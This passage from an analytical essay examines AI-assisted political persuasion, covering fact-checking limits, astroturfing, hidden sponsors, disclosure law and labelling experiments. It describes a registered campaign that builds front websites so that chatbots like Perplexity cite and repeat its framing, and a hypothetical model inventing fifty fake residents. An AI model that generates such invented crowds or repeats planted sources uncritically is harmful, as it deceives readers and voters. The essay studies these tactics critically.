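The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a provider can protect readers partly by making its model more accurate.

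Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These results support a truthfulness rule, because readers seem bad at protecting themselves from false claims. But the results also suggest that the rule would do little to weaken an influence operation, because an operator who replaced every false claim with a true one would probably lose little persuasive power.

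### Deception with true material

The posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills are one example of a covert campaign with a largely accurate message. Earlier evidence from social media suggests that accurate material can do more damage than falsehoods because more people see it.

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared stories about Covid-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that also discouraged vaccination. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how such stories changed willingness to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, then accounted for how many people had seen each one.

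The flagged stories did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Together they had 8.7 million views, while a single *Chicago Tribune* article had about 55 million. That article accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination and that health officials were investigating. Overall, the researchers estimated that unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged ones.

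The figures are estimates of what people intended, not counts of missed vaccinations, and unflagged stories may still have been inaccurate. The *Tribune* was doing ordinary journalism, not running an influence operation. But its article is a difficult case for any truthfulness rule, because a rule against false statements would not cover it, and a rule broad enough to cover it would stop a newspaper from reporting an official investigation.

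An influence operation can use such stories deliberately. The utility could have each of its fifty invented residents link to a genuine news report about a power cut, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any of the links.

### Checking a paragraph step by step

An automated fact-checker extracts the claims from a text, retrieves evidence about them, judges each claim against the evidence, and compares the results with a threshold. Suppose the utility submits this paragraph:

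> The neighbouring region capped prices in 2022, and its power cuts doubled. The cap cost the region's network company $40 million a year. Our own lines need $90 million of repairs. A cap here would mean more power cuts, and families deserve better.

The checker first extracts four factual claims: the date of the cap, the doubling, the company's loss and the repair bill. It sets aside the forecast and the opinion in the last sentence. The paragraph also implies that the cap caused the power cuts, which a checker that looks only for explicit statements will miss.

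Next, the checker looks for evidence. The law gives the date of the cap. The regulator's records show 400 power cuts in the year before the cap and 480 in the year after, an increase of 20%. The network company's accounts show it lost $38 million a year. No public source confirms or contradicts the repair bill.

The checker then gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, the scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025:

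| Claim | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cap came in during 2022 | Confirmed by the law | 98 |
| Power cuts doubled | They rose by 20% | 5 |
| The cap cost the company $40 million a year | The accounts show $38 million | 85 |
| The utility's lines need $90 million of repairs | None found | 50 |

The result now depends on the threshold. If the average score has to be above 50, the paragraph passes with 59.5, even though it contains an invented figure. If every claim has to score above 50, it fails. But it would still fail if the utility corrected the doubling, because the checker can't confirm the repair bill. The repair figure may be accurate, since companies often have unpublished information about their own equipment.

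A single pass mark works badly here. A provider should instead correct claims that the evidence contradicts and ask for a source when it finds no evidence. Even then, the utility could change "doubled" to "rose by 20%" and supply an engineer's report on its lines, and the paragraph would pass while still blaming the cap for storm damage.

### Errors in automated checking

Automated checkers are already useful for research. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with web search scored the claims, and on a sample its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare thousands of conversations, because many individual errors cancel out.

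The correlation between the checker's scores and the professionals' scores is less reassuring when a provider is deciding whether to grant a single request for an article. It doesn't show how often the checker and the professionals disagreed about whether a claim was accurate. A checker that scored every claim ten points too low would have the same correlation but would reject many more claims.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. An op-ed consisting of 20 true claims would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. If the error rate were 1%, the chance would still be 18%. Models newer than GPT-4o should make fewer mistakes, but a checker would have to be extremely accurate before a provider could justify refusing an article over a single flag.

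Checkers are also likely to do worse on the subjects people argue about most. After a power failure, the grid operator may not know the cause for weeks, and until then a search will mostly find guesses. It may also find websites set up to mislead AI systems. Anthropic now forbids its users to create such sites.

Contested science is difficult for a different reason. With nine studies against the price cap and one in its favour, a checker can report the balance accurately, but a score of 10 for the minority view would be misleading if the one favourable study were much better than the others. Deferring to official bodies would make the checker more consistent, but they are sometimes wrong. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government positions. That is sensible, though it means Claude can't settle an argument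 with a user just by citing an official position.

Misleading framing may be the hardest problem. A checker could try to predict what an ordinary reader would conclude from the article and then test that conclusion, which might reveal the storms. But readers draw different conclusions from the same text, and almost any one-sided article would give some of them a distorted picture.

### Who decides what is true

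A broad truthfulness rule needs somebody to settle these disputes, and there is no obvious candidate. A provider's employees can't be experts on energy policy in every country where the company has customers. The government proposed the price cap, so it is not a neutral judge. Professional fact-checkers have more relevant experience, but they still have to choose which claims to examine, and the side they examine more often will accuse them of bias.

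Besides its rule on political information, Anthropic's usage policy has broad prohibitions on misleading information about events, laws and regulations, and on false or misleading information about medicine, health or science. It also bans spreading conspiracy theories meant to target a particular person or group. Enforced literally, these rules would require Anthropic to judge arguments about diets, nuclear power and electricity prices, and the policy does not explain how it would do so.

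A narrow rule avoids most of the dispute. The same policy specifically mentions false information about voting procedures, and separately bans using deception to keep people from voting. If an election is on Tuesday, a message telling people to vote on Wednesday is false. Anyone can confirm the date with the election authority, and supporters of every party should agree on it. The harm is also hard to undo, because a voter who arrives a day late can't vote, whereas a reader who believes a false claim about the price cap may see a correction the next week.

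Some cases will still be difficult. A court might change the deadline for postal ballots a few days before an election, leaving some official web pages out of date. The claim that postal voting invites fraud is about election security, not voting procedures, and people disagree about how serious the risk is. A provider can avoid most of these arguments by limiting the rule to when, where and how people can vote, and who is eligible.

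A rule that narrow would not cover the utility's invented figure, but a ban on fabricated evidence would. To enforce the ban, the provider would only have to decide whether the utility had made up the number, not whether price caps cause power cuts. The ban could also cover invented quotations, studies and witnesses, whichever side used them. Sometimes the fabrication is clear from the request, as when a user asks for a statistic that merely sounds convincing. But if the utility makes up the figure beforehand and presents it as fact, the model will need to check the outage records to catch it.

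## Is it wrong to hide who is behind an argument?

Leaving a name off an argument is usually acceptable, but presenting a paid or invented speaker as independent is usually wrong. The difference matters most for version C, the op-ed by the secretly paid professor. Every fact in the op-ed is true, so a provider that forbids it needs a reason other than a ban on fabricated evidence.

### What readers learn from the source

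Readers can't check most of what they read, so they rely partly on what they know about the writer. The professor's readers can't inspect the utility's power lines, but they may reasonably trust the professor, who knows the subject and seems to have nothing to gain. If they knew about the fee, they might look harder at the evidence or see what another economist thinks. The utility, by hiding the fee, withholds a fact that would help them decide how far to trust the article.

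The obvious objection is that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a price cap leaves too little money for repairs, it does so whether a professor or a power company points it out. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a U.S. Supreme Court case about unsigned leaflets, Justice Stevens's majority opinion made a comparison to law school exams, which professors grade without knowing who wrote them. He thought the grades might even be more reliable that way. The utility could add that many people dislike power companies and would dismiss a sound argument if they knew it came from one.

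But blind grading works because the grader already knows the subject, while most newspaper readers know little about electricity networks. An exam paper without a name also gives no false impression of the student. The op-ed carries the professor's name and title to make it more convincing. If the utility wanted readers to judge the argument alone, it could publish the article unsigned instead of paying for a professor's signature.

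A better defence is that the professor opposed the cap all along, so the money changed nobody's mind. But money can still determine which opinion reaches readers. Suppose the utility approaches 20 energy economists. Nineteen think the cap would do no harm, so the utility pays the twentieth, who opposes it, to write. The twentieth is sincere, but readers don't hear from the other nineteen. Readers who know about the fee can at least suspect that the utility selected the opinion they are reading.

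### Hidden influence and manipulation

Another argument is that hiding the sponsor manipulates readers, which may wrong them even if the article does them no harm. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main accounts. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Alan Strudler similarly describes influence that works only because its target doesn't know how it works. The op-ed would persuade some readers even if it disclosed the fee, but it gets extra trust because readers don't know about the fee and think the professor is independent.

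Secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative without being secret, and many would consider it harmless for a cafeteria manager to influence people without their noticing by putting the fruit at eye level. On Claudia Mills's more precise account, a manipulator gives people bad reasons disguised as good ones. The professor's points about maintenance may be good reasons, but the byline implies a bad one, that an expert with no stake in the matter opposes the cap.

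The usual explanation of why this is wrong comes from Kant, who held that people should not treat others merely as means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this view, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to reason for their own ends rather than bypassing it. That fits version C well, because readers sensibly give weight to independent experts and the utility takes advantage of this.

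Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is the real problem. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people free to choose, and that much of it is benign, as in courtship. Readers of the op-ed can still decide whether to support the cap. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so critics of the op-ed must say which right it infringes. A right not to be deceived about whether a speaker is independent is much easier to defend than a right to know who paid for everything one reads, which is far too broad and would rule out most anonymous writing. Gibert's argument therefore narrows the case against hidden sponsors but does not defeat it.

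Marcia Baron argues for a presumption that manipulation is wrong, but she holds that the presumption doesn't apply in some settings and that stronger reasons can outweigh it. A novelist who invents a narrator wrongs nobody, because readers know they are reading fiction. A dissident who lies about where they live deceives readers, but the danger of arrest may justify the lie.

The same reasoning applies to advertising. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp have argued that advertisements that don't inform can manipulate people. Robert Arrington has argued that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips that its critics vastly overestimate its power. People who see an ordinary advertisement generally know that someone is selling something, but native advertising, which is paid material made to look like the articles around it, can hide this from them. That makes it objectionable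 even if Phillips is right about advertising in general, and a clear label largely removes the objection. Public relations firms can likewise draft articles and pitch them to editors without deceiving anyone, as long as they are open about who the client is.

### Invented crowds

Inventing fifty residents to back an argument misleads readers about what other people think. Chan (2024), in *Online astroturfing*, argues that this can do more far-reaching damage than spreading disinformation, because people tend to do what the crowd does. Harris (2023), in *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, argues that trolls and bots are in effect fake persons that interfere with the signals people use to learn from one another online.

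Following a crowd is often reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that price caps cause power cuts, and that each resident has a 60% chance of being right. If one resident blames the cap, the reader should move to 60%. If five residents reach that conclusion independently, the reader should move to about 88%. Real neighbours talk to each other and read the same news, so their agreement should move the reader to less than 88%. But if the utility invented all five residents, the reader has learned only that the utility opposes the cap, which was already clear, and should stay at 50%.

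In politics it matters how many residents agree with a claim, even though, as the utility might reply, popularity doesn't make the claim true. A minister deciding whether to impose the cap has good reason to ask how many voters object. A poll showing that most residents really do oppose the cap wouldn't help the utility's case, because the utility could simply cite the poll. Fifty unprompted complaints would also suggest that people feel strongly, which a poll answer doesn't show.

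In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 articles on astroturfing and concluded that whether something is astroturfing depends on who is involved, not on the content. They write that a politician who spreads disinformation under their own name is not astroturfing, while a group that poses as an individual is, even if its message is genuine.

Campaigns that recruit real people are harder to judge, because many of those people presumably mean what they say. The word "astroturfing" dates from 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen received a flood of letters against his plan to raise alcohol taxes and compared them to AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Alloing and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether the industry wrote and posted the letters itself or got citizens to sign them. In *The astroturfing industry*, Carrigan (2015) quotes a book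 about consultants who offer citizens incentives to take part in campaigns, so that legislators will see organised support for a client's cause.

Alloing and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the supporters are authentic and whether the sponsor is open. If the utility publicly asks its customers to write to the minister, it passes both tests. If it secretly funds a real customers' association, the members are authentic but the sponsor is hidden, and some researchers call that astroturfing too. If it pays people to express views they don't hold, the supporters are inauthentic even though they are real people.

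Incentives can make these cases hard to tell apart. A free bus to a public hearing helps people express a view they already have, whereas $50 for a letter may also buy the view it expresses. In either case, the utility should tell the minister what it provided.

### Anonymous leaflets and the Supreme Court

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, while others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax later reported her, and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100 under a law against unsigned campaign literature. She died during the case, but her executor continued it, and in 1995 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in her favour by seven to two.

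Stevens gave several reasons why an honest person might not sign their work. Some fear losing their job or being shunned, others value their privacy, and an unpopular writer may want a fair hearing. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers, their essays in favour of ratifying the US Constitution, as "Publius". Their opponents wrote as "Cato" and "Brutus". Stevens thought a name was like any other content that an author may include or leave out, and that the name of a private citizen unknown to readers tells them little.

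He also quoted a New York court's remark about readers of unsigned writing: "They can see it is anonymous." They can allow for that when they decide how much to believe. This is a good defence of McIntyre's leaflets, but it doesn't help the utility, because readers of the professor's op-ed see a name and a university and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The U.S. Supreme Court also did not say that people may invent speakers. Ohio had a separate rule against falsely identifying the source of a campaign statement. Stevens did not decide whether that rule was constitutional, but he cited it as a more direct way to deal with election fraud than banning all anonymous leaflets.

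Scalia (1995) dissented in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist. He noted that every state except California had a law of this kind, and argued that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability". He wrote that people who have to sign are less likely to lie or smear their opponents, and that the burden is slight because audiences already expect speakers to identify themselves. He would have exempted people who could show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals, but McIntyre had not shown this and had meant to put her name on all her leaflets.

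The accountability argument is the strongest part of this dissent, because a liar nobody can trace has little to fear. But one of Scalia's own examples of a dirty trick, a fake United Mine Workers newspaper produced by a Republican committee, was published under a false name rather than anonymously. A ban on impersonation would cover it without restricting unsigned leaflets. His exemption also has a practical weakness, because a dissident who claims it may have to explain the danger to officials, who may be the people the dissident fears.

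The U.S. Supreme Court was more favorable to disclosure in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010). The case is best known for allowing corporations to spend freely on election messages, but the justices also upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves, by eight votes to one according to the Campaign Legal Center. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television. Justice Kennedy wrote that disclosure helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages", and cited evidence from an earlier case that groups had run election advertisements under misleading names. Groups could still ask for an exemption if they showed a reasonable probability of reprisals, but Citizens United had disclosed its donors for years without reporting any harassment.

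The two rulings are easier to reconcile given that McIntyre was one person with a home computer, while Citizens United was an organisation buying airtime. The majority in 1995 had already said that reporting one's spending reveals less about a person than signing a political statement does. Justice Ginsburg added that a state might still require disclosure "in other, larger circumstances". The distinction also makes sense ethically, because the utility risks much less by giving its name than a lone critic does, and readers learn much more from it.

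Neither ruling settles what an AI provider should do. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private company may refuse to help with concealment that a state could not punish. Concealment can also deceive people even when it is legal.

### Four kinds of concealment

People often use "anonymity" for four different things:

- **Withholding a name** means leaving a message unsigned.
- **Using a pseudonym** means giving a real author another name.
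- **Inventing an independent person** means making up a speaker, such as a local resident or a doctor, whose supposed experience or neutrality adds weight.
- **Concealing payment** means hiding a sponsor's money behind a speaker who may be entirely real.

The table below applies each of them to five familiar cases.

| Case | Withholding a name | Using a pseudonym | Inventing a person | Concealing payment |
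|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechwriter | Acceptable, since the speaker answers for the speech | Acceptable | Wrong if the speech quotes a made-up voter | Wrong if an outside interest pays the writer |
| Ghostwritten op-ed | Acceptable for the ghostwriter | Acceptable for the ghostwriter | Wrong if nobody real stands behind the byline | Wrong if an interested third party pays |
| Think tank with undeclared donors | Acceptable for a staff author | Acceptable without false credentials | Wrong if it makes up an expert | Wrong if the donor has a stake in the subject |
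| Paid influencer | Acceptable | Acceptable as a stage name | Wrong if a "satisfied customer" doesn't exist | Wrong |
| Dissident | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong unless serious danger requires it | Wrong, though danger may justify not naming the sponsor |

Speechwriters can stay nameless because a minister who delivers a speech adopts it and has to answer questions about it. But if a utility company is secretly paying the speechwriter, the public needs to know that.

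A ghostwritten op-ed is honest as long as the person who signs it holds the views and has approved the text. If the article relies on personal experience, that experience must also be real. A ghostwriter can tidy up a doctor's account of a night without power in a hospital, but can't invent the events. A professor who hires a ghostwriter is also in a different position from one recruited by a utility to sign an article it has already written. Both professors may agree with every word, but the second is taking part in the utility's campaign.

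With think tanks, it matters what the donor paid for. Readers would care if the utility funded an institute's study of price caps, but few would care that it once gave a large institute 1% of its budget for research on schools. Donors sometimes face harassment, and an institute can address this by saying that an electricity company funded the study without naming it. This tells readers about the conflict of interest, though less than the company's name would.

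When followers decide whether to trust an influencer's recommendation, they need to know whether it was paid for. They may not know this even if they know the influencer has sponsors. Influencers sometimes say that everyone knows they take money, but if so, they lose nothing by labeling paid recommendations.

The dissident is the hardest case because the danger and the deception can both be real. It helps to ask what each false detail is for. A dissident who changes their age and home town is trying not to be found, while one who falsely claims to have been a judge may make readers more likely to believe an accusation of corruption. Danger can justify the false home town much more easily than the false career. A dissident can also disclose foreign funding without naming the funders.

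Leaving out a name can become deceptive when one sponsor does it many times. One unsigned leaflet from the utility doesn't mislead anyone about how many people share its view. Fifty unsigned leaflets, each in a different style and apparently from a different household, would be version D without the names.

### Is the provider an accomplice?

Someone who knowingly helps with a deception shares responsibility for it. When a model writes posts for fifty invented residents, the provider has supplied the labour and may have earned money from it. The provider might answer that it is like a printer, who is not to blame for every leaflet they print. Ohio's lawmakers evidently thought printers could be to blame, because the law that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in McIntyre's case prohibited printing unsigned campaign literature as well as writing it.

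The comparison with a printer works for version C but not for version D. A printer copies a finished text, but in version D the model is asked for fifty residents and makes them up, and it is clear from the request that they are fake. A provider that lets its model comply has done much more than a printer. In version C, the professor asks for an accurate op-ed and the provider doesn't know about the fee. The provider has helped cause the deception, but it is hard to call it an accomplice.

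Not knowing is a weaker excuse when the provider hasn't tried to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argues that people can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, by being reckless about their methods. The encyclopedia also considers whether an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent it. That discussion concerns systems that manipulate their own users, but a similar standard seems right for systems that help users manipulate other people. Providers know from their own investigations that operators ask for fake personas. A provider that took no steps to detect such requests would share some of the blame, even for accounts it had never looked at.

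An operator who gets a refusal can go to another model. This limits how much good a refusal does, but it doesn't excuse helping, just as an accountant who falsifies a company's books isn't excused because another firm would have done it.

A provider that required proof of identity from everyone who wanted help with an unsigned leaflet would create a list of anonymous critics that a government could demand. It can refuse to invent fifty residents without knowing who is asking. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result in McIntyre's case for historical reasons, recalled the New York printer John Peter Zenger. The colonial governor could not discover who had written anonymous attacks on him, and Zenger would not say, so the authorities prosecuted Zenger in 1735. The jury refused to convict.

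### Does the use of AI have to be disclosed?

Most of the arguments for disclosing a sponsor do not apply to disclosing the use of AI. Readers want to know that a utility is behind an op-ed on a price cap because the utility has an interest in the cap. A model that drafts the op-ed has no such interest, and the utility is responsible for the article whether or not a model drafted it.

The best argument for a label is that people treat good writing as a sign of effort. A legislator who gets a careful two-page letter may assume the constituent spent an evening on it, when a model produced it in seconds. But constituents have always been able to copy a campaign group's template or ask an articulate friend for help, and people who write poorly may care just as much. If a real person holds the view and chose to send the letter, the legislator is right about what matters most. The false impression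 of effort still matters, but it will matter less as legislators learn to expect AI help.

People should disclose AI use when others would otherwise be wrong about something they are relying on. Someone who confides in what seems to be a fellow voter should know if it is a chatbot, and a teacher who sets an essay to see what a student can do should know if AI wrote it. But if a model makes up a constituent's story about a power cut, labeling the story as AI-written won't fix the deception, because the legislator will still think the power cut happened.

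### A rule against false beliefs

The sponsorship rule that best withstands these objections forbids creating a false belief about who speaks, who pays or how many agree. It does not require anyone to give a name, so an unsigned leaflet complies, as does a pseudonym that adds no false authority. "Who speaks" means who stands behind the message, so speechwriters and AI drafting are normally fine. The case of the professor breaks the rule on who pays, and the case of the fifty residents breaks it on who speaks and how many agree.

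Silence is difficult to judge because the professor never says "nobody paid me". It should count as deception when the audience would reasonably take it to mean that there is nothing to disclose. Readers expect an academic writing an op-ed to disclose a fee from a company with a stake in the argument, but they don't expect this of the author of an unsigned leaflet. These expectations differ between countries and publications, so the same silence may mislead readers of one newspaper but not another.

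The rule should also cover only falsehoods that could reasonably change how much weight the audience gives the message. McIntyre signed some of her leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had acted alone except for some help from her son and a friend. Read strictly, the plural overstated how many people were behind the leaflets. But most readers would not have taken it as proof of a large organisation, and other parents surely disliked the tax, so it would be absurd to treat her like someone who invents fifty named residents.

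## What does the law require sponsors to disclose, and do readers notice?

US federal law would not usually require the secretly paid professor in version C to disclose the utility's fee, but the EU's rules on political advertising probably would. A provider could borrow wording from both. Experiments suggest that people are harder to persuade when they are told that an AI has instructions to change their mind. A prominent label telling them that they are talking to an AI doesn't have this effect, although they remember it.

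### Rules that make sponsors identify themselves

| Rule | Who must disclose | What they disclose | To whom | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US endorsement guides | Endorsers and advertisers | Payments and other connections | The audience | Political messages, and connections the audience expects |
| US campaign disclaimers | Whoever pays for a covered election advert | Who paid, and whether the candidate authorised it | The audience | Most issue adverts, unpaid online posts and most influencer posts |
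| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People in the US working for foreign interests | The client, contracts and payments | The Justice Department, the public and the audience | Ordinary commerce, and legal, religious, academic and artistic work |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors and publishers | The sponsor, who controls it, the money and any targeting | The audience and a public repository | Personal opinions, and editorial content nobody paid for |

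The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising in the US, publishes the endorsement guides. Endorsers must disclose a connection with the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The connection can be a payment, a free product or a family tie. An influencer paid to promote toothpaste can comply by adding "#ad" to the post.

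This test would suit an AI provider because it depends on what the audience would otherwise assume. But the FTC applies it only to commerce. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, note that the guidance doesn't cover political partnerships. Under the guides, the professor would have to disclose a fee from the utility for praising its home batteries, but not a fee for arguing against a price cap.

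US campaign disclaimers, the "paid for by" notices, apply mainly to adverts that support or oppose candidates, so an advert about a price cap would rarely need one under federal law. They also name only the group that paid, so a group called Citizens for Reliable Power could put its name on an election advert without mentioning that the utility supplied most of its money. The group may have to report some donors separately, but a viewer would have to look them up.

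The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires much more disclosure. People who do political or publicity work in the US for a foreign government, party or company must register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and accounts, and label the material they distribute. The law could apply to the professor only if the sponsor were foreign.

### The EU's wider definition

The European Union's political advertising regulation comes much closer to covering version C. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, and it covers messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" as well as elections. An advert against a price cap is therefore political advertising even if it never mentions a candidate.

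The regulation exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity, which protects an unpaid critic who prefers to stay anonymous. It also exempts editorial content such as op-eds, unless someone pays specifically for their preparation or publication. The professor's fee would probably end that exemption. The op-ed would then need a prominent label identifying it as a political advert and naming the utility and any company that controls it. A fuller notice would state the amount paid and whether the money came from public or private sources, and from inside or outside the EU.

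Two parts of the regulation would be especially useful to an AI provider. It defines a sponsor as the person "at whose request or on whose behalf" someone prepares or publishes an advert, so a person who directs the work can be a sponsor without paying for it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether payment is necessary. The regulation also requires companies that sell advertising services to ask customers whether a message is political. Customers must answer truthfully, and the seller must demand a correction if an answer is obviously wrong. An AI provider could ask a similar question of businesses that order campaign material, without requiring every user to prove their identity.

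The regulation still has gaps. The label apparently doesn't have to name someone who makes a general donation to a campaign group but doesn't control it or pay for a particular advert. Most of the labelling duties fall on businesses that sell or publish political advertising. If the utility's own staff post fifty messages on a free social network, nobody has sold any advertising, so it is unclear who would have to add the labels.

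The law also bans advertising businesses, in the three months before an election or referendum, from selling adverts about that vote to sponsors based outside the EU or under foreign control, even if the adverts are honestly labelled. This rule excludes particular actors, as Twitter did with state media.

### Influencers who don't mention the money

Paid influencers are a large gap in the US rules, because federal campaign disclaimers usually don't apply to their posts. Campaigns and their agencies can pay real people with real followers, and many of these influencers may already agree with the message. Linzer and colleagues note that clients can also hire groups of influencers to make a subject look popular, a tactic that closely resembles coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

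NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how readily influencers would hide a payment. According to its account, quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), it emailed 60 political influencers in October, posing as an invented consulting firm. It offered up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, on condition that they didn't tell viewers about the money. Twenty-one said they were interested and didn't object to the condition, while five declined.

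NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports a headline figure of 35%, which is 21 influencers out of everyone it emailed. They had only expressed interest, and some might have backed out before posting. Even so, few of those who replied seem to have minded the secrecy.

*Political Influencers Are Lying to You. We Are Not* (NEWSGIRLS, 2026) summarises two newspaper investigations, which found cases on both sides of US politics. The *New York Times* found that campaigns had paid liberal creators, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, while the creators publicly praised or endorsed the candidates paying them. The *Washington Post* found that the Pentagon had given government positions to several conservative and military influencers, who kept defending the defence secretary without disclosing that they worked for the government. A "paid for by" notice fits the Pentagon case poorly, because the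 influencers had jobs rather than fees for particular posts. The FTC's broader idea of a connection would fit better.

California's political ethics commission investigated posts by influencers who didn't disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, but closed the case without fines. *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in August that the state was considering penalties for such posts. The same month, Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna proposed a federal bill that would require influencers to disclose payments from foreign governments (Anderson, *Who's Really Paying for Those Viral Posts?*, 2026). The bill would not cover domestic campaigns.

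Platform bans can make the secrecy worse. TikTok forbids paid political content, but Linzer and colleagues note that campaigns hire creators to post there anyway, and that creators can easily evade the ban by not disclosing the deal. A creator who labels the video gives TikTok the evidence it needs to remove it. An AI provider that bans all campaign work gives users a similar incentive to hide what the text is for, since disclosing it makes a refusal more likely.

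Disclosure wouldn't satisfy everyone. In a July survey by the Rainey Center, 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if the payments were disclosed. But secret payments also hurt influencers who take no money. Linzer and colleagues observe that commenters now regularly accuse creators of being paid, and unpaid creators can't easily prove them wrong.

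### Rules on labelling AI-made content

The main AI-labelling law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* summarise its duties. Companies that build chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and companies whose models generate content must add machine-readable marks to it, such as watermarks. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as any AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

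Systems already on the market in August had a grace period that ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Another firm, Ropes & Gray, says fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The exemption for reviewed text matters most for advocacy. It applies only if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication and someone has reviewed the text. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the Commission's guidelines require a substantive review, and that any significant AI edit after the final approval ends the exemption.

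If Claude drafted the professor's op-ed, the professor revised it, and a newspaper editor checked and published it, Article 50 would normally not require an AI label. If the newspaper added one anyway, readers would learn about the use of AI but not about the utility's fee.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a proposed US federal bill that OpenAI supports, would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The ban would not cover an accurate AI-written op-ed, even if its sponsor were hidden.

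### A registered campaign to influence chatbots

FARA's labels are meant for human readers, but some contractors now write for machines. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for a time, registered his firm Clock Tower X in September 2025 to work for Israel's foreign ministry. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the contract included websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". That means the firm would publish material for chatbots to find and repeat.

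The initial contract was worth $6 million. It has since grown to $46.5 million, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The paper also says that most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month. The news site Drop Site asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites.

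These examples show that chatbots use the material, but not that it changed their answers. Perplexity might have answered yes without Parscale's site. His team told Axios it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

Every site has a statement at the bottom saying that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel, as FARA requires. Anyone who visits a site and scrolls down can learn who the sponsor is, but someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may not. AI companies could reduce this problem by having their models mention the statement whenever they rely on a page that has one.

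The footer also makes it harder to apply Anthropic's rule against planting content that disguises its origin where AI systems look for answers, because someone who used Claude to build similar sites could argue that the footer reveals the origin. But Parscale confirmed to the *Washington Examiner* that he was using front websites, according to the paper's article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. If a site's name and design suggest an independent organisation, a footer is weak evidence that the owner wanted people to know it wasn't independent.

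### Experiments on AI labels

The best recent evidence suggests that labeling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

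On average, the messages moved people 9.74 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by about a tenth of a point between messages with the AI label and messages with no label, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

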